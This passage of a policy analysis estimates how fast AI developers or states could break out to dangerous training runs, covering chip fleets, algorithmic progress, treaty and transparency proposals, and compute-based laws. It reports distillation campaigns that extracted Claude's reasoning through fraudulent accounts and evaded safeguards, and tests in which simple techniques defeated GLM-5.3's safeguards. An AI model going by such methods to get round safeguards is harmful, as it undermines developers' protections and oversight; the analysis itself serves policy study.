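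Denain and Wu warn that these are shares of spending, and that experiments perform fewer operations per dollar because they leave chips idle more often. But spending is arguably the better measure for breakout time, because it covers all the hours a programme occupies its chips, including idle ones. If the final run takes 29 days on 500,000 chips and accounts for a tenth of the programme, the whole programme would occupy those chips for about 300 days. If the final run's share were the same as MiniMax's, the programme would take about 130 days.

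Even so, 300 days is probably an overestimate for a single breakout, since OpenAI's research budget covered many models and some of the work was for later ones. The amount of work remaining also depends on when the actor decides to break out. A company that has finished its experiments has only the final run and the training that follows it left to do. When Anthropic postponed its main training stage in November, it continued smaller-scale research, so less work could remain at the end of the delay than at the start.

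Companies behind the frontier can learn from the leaders, so in theory they can skip many experiments and spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu rightly draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

Some of the work can't be sped up with more chips. Berg and Ho point out that a large jump in scale usually requires trial runs at intermediate sizes, each of which takes time. They suggest this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took OpenAI longer than expected. For a developer with a very large fleet, the trial runs could take longer than the final run, much as building the weapon came to take Iran longer than enriching the uranium.

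Post-training takes up a larger share of training time than of FLOP, because reinforcement learning involves so much inference that it uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume it achieves 5 to 20 per cent utilisation in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, a difference that shows how little outsiders know about the true figure. A reinforcement learning stage of 10²⁶ FLOP on 500,000 H100s would take six days at 40 per cent utilisation but 23 days at 10 per cent.

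### What could shorten the time

A developer that already has a strong model can skip pretraining and go straight to that 23-day stage, and others can download a strong model. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October. An actor that has never pretrained anything could therefore start less than a year behind the frontier. It is much less clear whether post-training alone could close the remaining gap, because that depends on how much of the leaders' advantage comes from larger pretraining runs.

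Developers could also train on chips that now serve customers. OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If OpenAI moved all its inference chips to training, it would double the chips available and, in theory, halve the training time. But the move would be obvious because it would cut off around a billion users. Moving a fifth of the inference chips would be easier to pass off as a shortage, but it would increase the number of training chips by only a fifth.

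The formula also assumes that all the chips can work on one run, which is easiest at a single site. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest is now SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger at 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100e. At 40 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2 could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under two weeks. Horinger would need about six months, and probably longer in practice, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

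A developer can also add capacity by renting chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, from xAI. A fleet of that size could do the same run in 48 days. Building a new site takes longer. Berg and Ho note that xAI built the first Colossus cluster in just over four months, but that even 16 months would normally be very impressive. A developer without a suitable site would therefore probably spend more time on construction than on the final run, which would give others more time to notice.

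### Algorithmic progress

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. According to an estimate in the Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the FLOP needed for a fixed level of language model performance halve every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies this estimate to the 145-day run on 100,000 H100s, with no change in the chips.

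| Time for the required FLOP to halve | Run today | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 145 days | 80 days | 44 days |
| 8 months | 145 days | 51 days | 18 days |
| 5 months | 145 days | 27 days | 5 days |

After two years, projections from the fast and slow ends of the interval differ by a factor of more than eight. The underlying data end in 2023, before reasoning models, so the true rate today could lie outside the interval.

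Research on image classifiers gives a similar range. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, cited in Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2025), found that the compute needed to match a well-known classifier fell by 97.7 per cent between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later estimated a halving time of nine months, using data up to 2022. Pilz and colleagues add that progress comes mostly in separate jumps, which these rates average out. A single discovery could shorten breakout time abruptly, and other governments might not learn of it until later.

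### More actors at a fixed level, leaders further ahead

Cheaper computing has the same effect as better algorithms for anyone with a fixed budget. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues combine the two trends into compute efficiency, the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. They describe two effects of its growth. The access effect is that more actors can reach a given level of performance because it becomes cheaper. The performance effect is that every actor, including the leaders, gets a better model for a given budget.

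They illustrate this with three groups: companies that spend heavily to advance the frontier, firms with substantial but smaller budgets, and individuals or academics with little compute. Suppose a dangerous ability appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. The big spenders reach it first. As efficiency improves, the second group reaches it and eventually the third does too, but by then the leaders have abilities that nobody else has. In the basic model, each group's spending stays constant, and everyone benefits equally from new methods and uses only models they have trained themselves. In reality, the leaders have increased their spending and keep some methods secret, which should widen their lead, while open-weight models help everyone else catch up.

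Breakout time therefore falls every year for a fixed level of danger, as in the table, but may hardly change for the moving frontier. Under a cap of 100,000 H100e, a dangerous run that would take 145 days when the cap was set could take only 18 days two years later, even if nobody bought another chip. Frontier runs, however, are also growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, close to the growth in the size of frontier runs, so a frontier run probably uses about the same share of a leading developer's chips as before.

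Pilz and colleagues also consider the case where performance gains stop being useful beyond some point. The performance effect then weakens while the access effect continues, so the leaders gradually lose their advantage. If gains remain useful, the leaders have a period in which only they have a new ability and can prepare defences against it. This helps only if they discover the ability through testing and a defence is possible. For example, a model that finds cures may not be able to counter a toxin designed by a slightly weaker model.

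Some dangerous abilities may need very little compute. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, which a hundred H100s could perform in about 40 minutes. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but no plausible limit on chips would prevent people from training the smaller, specialized models that are exceptions.

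### How many chips there are

Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Probably only 12 to 16 million were in operation, because data centres need time to install new chips. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install them in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. The totals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compare chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which may not match their performance on real workloads. The upper end of most of its 90 per cent intervals is about twice the lower end. The count leaves out smaller manufacturers and includes retired chips, though neither should change the total much.

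Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that total chip capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, it would rise from 20 million H100e in December 2025 to about 50 million by December 2026. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, also according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some evidence suggests that this growth has slowed further, but it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of the chips it makes for Google, more than OpenAI was using in total at the end of 2025.

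### Which companies hold them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total. But the companies that own chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, and Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably uses less than half of the company's chips. A capacity threshold that applied only to owners would miss OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers.

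Epoch AI has separately estimated how much compute the five best-equipped US developers use for research, training and inference combined. The last column of the table shows how long each would take to complete a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training run if it used its whole fleet at 40 per cent utilisation. No developer could quite do this, so the times are lower limits.

| Developer | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
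|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 9 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 12 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 15 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 24 |

A run ten times larger, near the frontier extrapolated for late 2026, would take ten times as long on the same fleets, or 83 days for OpenAI. All five fleets have almost certainly grown since these estimates. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the two parent companies divide their chips among AI research, cloud customers and the systems that choose advertisements.

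The five used about 6 million H100e, which Epoch AI thinks was less than half of the chips in operation. The rest served smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models, and much else. Organisations that nobody would expect to train a frontier model therefore held most of the world's capacity, although some could rent or sell it to a developer that would.

### Which countries hold them

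Estimates of China's share range from 5 to 15 per cent, mainly because they measure different things. Epoch AI counts chips owned by Chinese companies and puts their share at just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The New York Times, quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, put Chinese companies' total at about 1.16 million H100e, nearly five times the total at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate in *AI chips* counts chips by where they end up, not who owns them, and gives China about 10 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 and the United States 72 per cent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* measures Chinese companies' share by electrical power and gets around 11 per cent, presumably higher than Epoch AI's 5 per cent because their chips use more electricity for the same work. The 15 per cent estimate comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older survey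 of large clusters that gave the United States about 75 per cent.

The ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers took over 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. It also found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled through Malaysia. Epoch doubts that smuggling on this scale could come close to closing the gap with the United States, which would take millions of chips. Breakout would take far fewer. If most of the 100,000 chips were H100s and one buyer gathered them in one place, that buyer could repeat the largest training run of known size in about five months.

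### A national crash programme

Governments could also pool chips that several companies now hold. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it combined private computing resources in one project and spent about $244 billion a year on it, the same share of its economy as it spent on the Apollo programme at its peak. The run would be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and about 500 times the size of the largest known at the time.

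Berg and Ho projected a fleet of 27 million H100e running for 100 days. With 40 per cent utilisation and the faster 8-bit arithmetic, the breakout formula gives 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which agrees with their headline figure. The chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than the average consumption of New York City. Berg and Ho thought the government could obtain the power, since energy companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 and the government has legal powers to put its own orders first.

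The chip stock has probably already outgrown part of the projection. If the world had about 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and the United States held some 70 per cent of them, the country had about 35 million, more than the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. Not all of those chips would be installed, and very few sit at any one site. Pooling them would still be a huge undertaking, but the chips needed would already exist.

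Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation alone would give the largest training run four to five times as much compute, with no extra power and the usual share of chips devoted to that run. A country could therefore shorten its breakout time without increasing its total compute, and an inspector who checked only that total would see no change. Berg and Ho assume full political support and do not predict that such a project will happen. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan, which might prompt the project, could also cut off the supply of new chips. They also acknowledge that the trial runs needed for such a large jump would take time however many chips the project had.

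## What else does capacity consist of besides chips?

Latent capacity also includes training methods, data, skilled staff and the weights of existing models (their parameters, stored as files). All except staff are far easier to copy than a data centre is to build. Some proposals would restrict them directly, but there is little evidence so far on whether governments could make such restrictions work.

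### Algorithms

In this debate, "algorithms" means the whole training recipe, including the model's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the many small fixes that keep a large run stable. Other developers can learn a better recipe from a paper or from a researcher who changes jobs.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would limit the size of training runs and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on computing would not hold without limits on research. They use an estimate that,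 as algorithms improved, the size of cluster that inspectors have to watch would fall by a factor of three each year. After three years, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to 16 ÷ 27, or about 0.6 of a chip, to have the same effect. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would certainly be wrong.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, by itself cut the number of operations needed for training by a factor of about 7.2, as much as roughly two years of progress would. A different approach to AI might need very few chips from the start.

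Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research: substantially better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, better ways of making AI chips, and better chip designs. A division of the treaty organisation would sort this work into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and prohibited research, which they would have to prevent. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

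Verification would depend mostly on people. Each country would appoint an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explain the rules to them and punish violations. US and Chinese officials would interview people who had done restricted research or now worked close to it. They would also track where those people worked and place auditors in organisations such as former AI companies. A researcher's home government could supervise the interviews. This would protect the researcher from mistreatment, but few people would reveal a secret state project in front of one of that state's officials.

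The provisions for whistleblowers partly address this problem. Governments would have to ban retaliation against informants and their families, treat non-disclosure agreements as void where they cover violations, and offer asylum and safe travel documents. Informants could report anonymously. The treaty still allows medium-sized training runs with approved methods, so inspectors could also check which methods developers use. A developer that used an unfamiliar method would reveal that somebody had been doing restricted research.

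No government has tried such a system for AI, and the nuclear precedents cover only parts of it. IAEA inspectors can interview plant operators, but Scher and colleagues point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't protect informants from their own government. They expect intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort with many researchers and chips, but concede that a few people with ordinary hardware might go unnoticed. The restrictions would probably affect open research most. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending funding and publication could slow the field a great deal even if some work continued in secret.

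### Publishing the research instead

In Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, the United States and China also slow AI development together, but they handle research in nearly the opposite way. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* describes "total research transparency", under which frontier developers would immediately publish nearly all their training code, algorithms and experiments. Weights and much of the training data would stay inside monitored data centres. Anyone could buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models.

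The plan's main argument for making the research public is that governments would probably regulate badly otherwise. Officials who want technical advice about the latest models now have to ask employees of the companies they are trying to regulate. If the research were public, academics and competing companies could check whether a model was safe and whether its developer had hidden an agenda in its training. Developers would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, since competitors could copy any improvement at once.

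A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the incentive would remain because a developer would still gain from being first. The reader also worries that people could use newly published techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerous. This is a serious problem for latent capacity, because publication would give better methods to everyone with chips, including countries outside the agreement.

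The plan also describes two arrangements that are more secretive. Under "filtered transparency", researchers would work inside a secure site that they could enter and leave, and auditors would publish edited reports. Under "algorithmic security", researchers and auditors would stay on the site and could not communicate with anyone outside. The authors think this confinement is necessary because people can memorise many algorithmic ideas.

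A co-author of Plan A has estimated how much progress a covert project could obtain under each arrangement. The calculation assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data, and half from the computing power spent on training, which a covert project could obtain only by stealing weights:

share of progress leaked = ½ × share of algorithms and data leaked + ½ × share of weights leaked

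| Arrangement | Algorithms and data leaked | Weights leaked | Total progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

The co-author's table labels the figures for algorithms "defended", but the totals add up only if the figures are the shares leaked, as the *AI 2040 transparency plan* labels them. The plan calls them very rough guesses and says its authors are not security experts. Nearly all the leakage in each row comes from algorithms and data, so the totals depend heavily on that column. They also depend on the even split. If algorithms and data accounted for 80 per cent of progress, the totals would be 56, 38 and 11 per cent. The ranking would stay the same, but full publication would give a covert project more than half of what the open developers achieved.

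The authors accept the larger leak because they fear poor regulation more than covert projects. Their main protection against leaks is to slow the discovery of new algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a variant that would limit capabilities mainly by limiting compute, and describes it as more enforceable. That is plausible, since inspectors can find chips more easily than ideas. But Scher and colleagues' threefold annual decline would still weaken a limit on compute unless something also slowed algorithmic research.

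### Free speech and academic freedom

Article VIII would prevent people from publishing and teaching mathematics and code, which many democracies protect as speech. Scher and colleagues look for precedents in US law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information on certain nuclear topics is "born secret", meaning it is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even someone with no access to government files. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

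Cryptography is probably a closer comparison, because private companies and universities did much of the research. Until 1996 the United States classed encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. But strong encryption software had been circulating on the internet since 1991, and in 1996 a federal judge held that source code is speech. A government can therefore restrict research for decades, but it may fail to contain the results and may lose in court.

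Academics would find it hard to judge which research is restricted. A statistician who finds a way to fit large models using less computing power may not know whether it would help to train a general-purpose AI, and the treaty organisation could later change the restricted categories. Scher and colleagues propose that the organisation answer researchers' questions about what is restricted. A cautious university might still avoid whole subjects, particularly since the authors say penalties may need to be severe.

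Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that it is necessary here because superintelligence could cause human extinction. They add that the alternative may be worse for liberty, since perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Their argument is strong if superintelligence is close and cannot yet be made safe, but someone who doubts either premise has much less reason to accept the restrictions.

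Researchers could also restrict themselves. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for recombinant DNA research that banned some especially dangerous experiments. Voluntary guidelines avoid most of the legal objections, but they would give rival governments little assurance, and AI companies have a much stronger commercial reason to continue than the biologists had.

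The full-publication version of Plan A would leave researchers free to speak but force companies to give up trade secrets, for which they might demand compensation. The most secretive version would confine researchers to a site, which restricts their liberty far more than a ban on publishing.

### Data and the outputs of other models

Developers pretrain models on a corpus, a huge collection of web pages, books, code and other material. Anyone with the means can collect much of this material, but choosing and cleaning it takes time. Reinforcement learning requires environments, which are sets of tasks with software that scores the model's attempts. Building good environments takes skill, but they can spread as easily as any other software.

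A developer can also distil somebody else's model, using its answers as training data. Records of that model's reasoning are especially valuable because they show the new model how to reach an answer. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but in 2026 US companies accused Chinese competitors of secretly distilling US models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reported that by September Anthropic was naming at least seven laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over nine times the total it had reported for the three companies in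 February. Alibaba allegedly added to each request a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, then trained its Qwen models on the results. Moonshot allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days without telling them which model was answering.

Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) supports the accusations and describes distillation as the core of the Chinese firms' strategy. The US government advisory wrongly lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025.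 This error does not refute the general accusation, which OpenAI has also made about Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

The agencies say that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate how much time it saves. However, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or eliminate the need for advanced computing, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Anthropic also says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. Distillation would therefore probably shorten the experiments and post-training in a breakout much more than the pretraining.

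Distillation is not illegal in itself, although it can breach a company's terms of service. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions and export restrictions against Chinese firms whose secret distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. The Straits Times reports that, in talks that month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against theft but made no firm commitment.

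The best available evidence on controlling data comes from companies' own defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new measures cut the data taken by around 90 to 99 per cent. The measures include filters that block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* puts the filters' false positive rate at under 0.1 per cent. Anthropic made both measurements itself, and it can only count the extraction it detects. A 90 per cent reduction would also still leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three companies in the February report had obtained together.

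CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic expects distillers to keep adapting to its defences, and the company to keep adapting in response. Anthropic says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. IBTimes UK describes anonymously sourced claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Claude became harder to distil, though nobody has published records that would confirm this. If the claims are right, one company's defences do little to limit a competitor's capacity unless the other leading developers adopt similar ones.

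### Model weights

Weights give a developer the largest head start and are quick to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, occupies a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit internet connection could transmit in about 13 minutes. Plan A would therefore limit all the data leaving a research data centre to about one megabyte a second, so that the same file would take more than 11 days to send. The plan also requires a public copy of everything that leaves, so a thief would have to disguise the file.

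Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, hoping to use a Claude model before its release. The criminal stole access keys from some of Anthropic's customers, but every attempt to reach the model failed. Reaching the model would not have given the criminal its weights, and one criminal's failure is weak evidence of how well companies could resist a government's intelligence service.

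Nobody needs to steal a model's weights if the developer releases them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) describes an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can build complete cyberattacks without human help. Five months earlier, Anthropic, which employs Fasano and colleagues, had announced the first model with that ability and given it only to selected defenders. In simulated tests, simple techniques overcame GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues found that the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards, a comparison that favours their employer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 highly capable in its own assessment.

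According to CNN Chile, Anthropic says that Z.ai distilled cybersecurity skills from US models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai allegedly tried Anthropic's more advanced Claude Fable 5 first, but switched to an older Claude model and another company's model when Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. If so, skills US companies had tried to restrict are now in a model anyone can download. Z.ai cannot recall the copies, which both attackers and defenders can use.

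In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In May, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so nobody knows how well the rule would have worked. The rule exempted open-weight models, and it would not have applied to a model that a Chinese company trained and released in China.

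### People

Capacity also includes experienced researchers, whom developers can hire but cannot copy. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They start with the 2,708 contributors named in announcements and papers on six models, then allow for companies that publish no such lists. Three US companies account for 2,164 of those names and three Chinese companies for 544, or about 20 per cent. This split is only a rough guide to where the researchers live, since the companies employ people abroad and may count contributors differently.

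The number of people who could lead a frontier training run is probably much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. By comparison, about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences. A government could plausibly keep track of 150 people, or even 5,000. Tracking 70,000 would be much more intrusive, and some of them could learn to do the work if the few experts became unavailable.

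Governments already restrict what some experts may do. Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States. Since 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have also needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China. A government could extend such rules to training methods, but this would disrupt companies that recruit worldwide and would not stop a country from using its own experts.

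Another approach is to pay experts to do something else. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, gave Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful work and contact with foreign colleagues. A 1992 US law also offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons or other advanced technology. The success of these programmes is difficult to judge, because nobody can observe how many of the scientists would otherwise have helped another country build weapons.

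The Soviet scientists had lost much of their income, so modest support could keep them in civilian work. Frontier AI researchers are expensive, but there are few of them. Paying all 5,000 a million dollars a year would cost $5 billion, about 2 per cent of the annual budget that Berg and Ho imagined for a national AI project. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than ambition, since many researchers want to build more capable systems and might turn down a well-paid job doing something else.

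Recruiting another country's experts can also increase the recruiter's capacity. After the Second World War the United States hired German rocket engineers, partly for their skills and partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. A visa programme for AI researchers could reduce one country's latent capacity while adding to another's, so rivals might not regard it as arms control.

### AI as a substitute for researchers

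Rules about people become less effective if AI can do their work. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that the models of the time did not seem capable of contributing substantially to superintelligence research, but that judgement soon became outdated. Anthropic says that Alibaba has used Claude to build its internal training systems and to advance its research on model architectures and reinforcement learning environments, according to Infobae. The NSA, CISA and FBI say in their advisory that MiniMax used Claude to write, analyse and improve its internal software. These accounts come from the companies' accusers and do not show how many researchers the companies would otherwise have needed, but they suggest that a developer can now get some of the expertise it lacks from another company's model.

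Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasts that AI research will be automated between 2028 and 2033. Even partial automation would help a country with plenty of chips and few specialists, because it could use some of the chips to run AI systems that do research. Partial automation would also weaken the verification system in Article IX. Officials could learn little from employment records about research done by models, and a covert project with ten employees would have fewer potential whistleblowers than one with five hundred.

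Inspectors would then have to check what finished models were doing as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues consider checking finished models much harder, because an AI doing research is running inference, just as it does in ordinary customer service. Plan A would allow AI systems to do AI research only inside the monitored research data centres, under stricter controls than other uses. That would help with declared facilities, but a covert project with its own chips and a downloaded model could still do the research unmonitored.

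## Which laws already reach capacity?

Most laws on frontier AI apply to a developer only when it trains a model. Between October 2023 and January 2025, a US executive order called for reports on large computing clusters, regardless of how they were used. US export controls go further and limit how many advanced chips some foreign companies can buy and, since November 2026, rent. They do not restrict the chips that American companies hold at home.

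| Law or rule | Trigger | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or the start of such a run | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order of 2023 | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or a cluster above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Revoked |
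| US AI Diffusion Rule | The export of advanced chips or closed model weights | Rescinded, never enforced |
| US remote access rule | The supply of chips to data centres that serve companies from China and other restricted countries | In force |

### Laws triggered by a model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, as Heim and Koessler explain. The Act counts the "cumulative amount of computation used for training", which includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in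 about three days, so the notice could arrive after the training run had ended.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10²⁶ figure. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese AI law that included training compute among the criteria for "critical AI", which would need extra safety measures.

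None of the three laws would apply to a company that owned a million H100s and had never trained a large model. They probably cover all the leading developers, because each has already trained a model above the thresholds. But the duties concern a developer's models and how it manages their risks, so a developer could double its number of chips without having to tell a regulator.

A fixed FLOP threshold also covers less as algorithms improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months, a developer could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model two years later with an eighth as many operations and have no obligations under California's SB 53. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the AI Act lets the Commission amend its threshold to account for better algorithms and hardware, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The center worries that legal definitions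 will diverge. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that two existing terms already differ, since the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and the "dual-use foundation models" of the 2023 US order are not synonyms.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal testing body develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would make the laws more accurate about models but move them further from covering latent capacity.

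### The duty to report clusters

The 2023 executive order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require any company or person that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Until the department set different thresholds, a cluster counted if it had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, was in a single data centre and had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits a second.

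A cluster of 100,000 H100s would just reach that threshold. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the order's threshold for models, would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

A government that learned of such a cluster on the day it started working would have had about a month's notice before the owner could finish training a model that the order also covered. The notice would have been shorter for a larger cluster and about five months for a run the size of Grok 4's. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* notes that the order did not specify the numerical precision at which to count operations. At 8-bit precision, about 50,000 H100s would have been enough to trigger a report.

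The two thresholds also worked well together. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that definitions based on training compute relate directly to hardware, so governments could align them with rules on computing infrastructure. A regulator who knows a cluster's speed can calculate the largest training run it could have completed since the last report and compare that with the runs its owner has declared.

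The single-site condition left a bigger gap than the missing precision did. An owner with 60,000 H100s at each of two connected sites would not have had to report either. In September 2024 the Commerce Department published a draft rule (Federal Register, 2024) that dropped this condition, so connected sites would count together. The draft also raised the minimum connection speed to 300 gigabits a second and excluded the higher computing speeds that manufacturers advertise using "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros.

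Under the draft, companies would notify the department every quarter of any large run or cluster they planned in the next six months, then have 30 days to answer its questions about matters such as security and test results. Suppose a company filed its notice on April 15 and decided the next day to connect 100,000 H100s it already had at separate sites. Its next notice would be due on July 15. If it could start training at once, it could have performed about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by then, three times the threshold for models. This delay matters much less for a new cluster, because even xAI's first Colossus took just over four months to build, and an honest company would have had to report the plan during that time.

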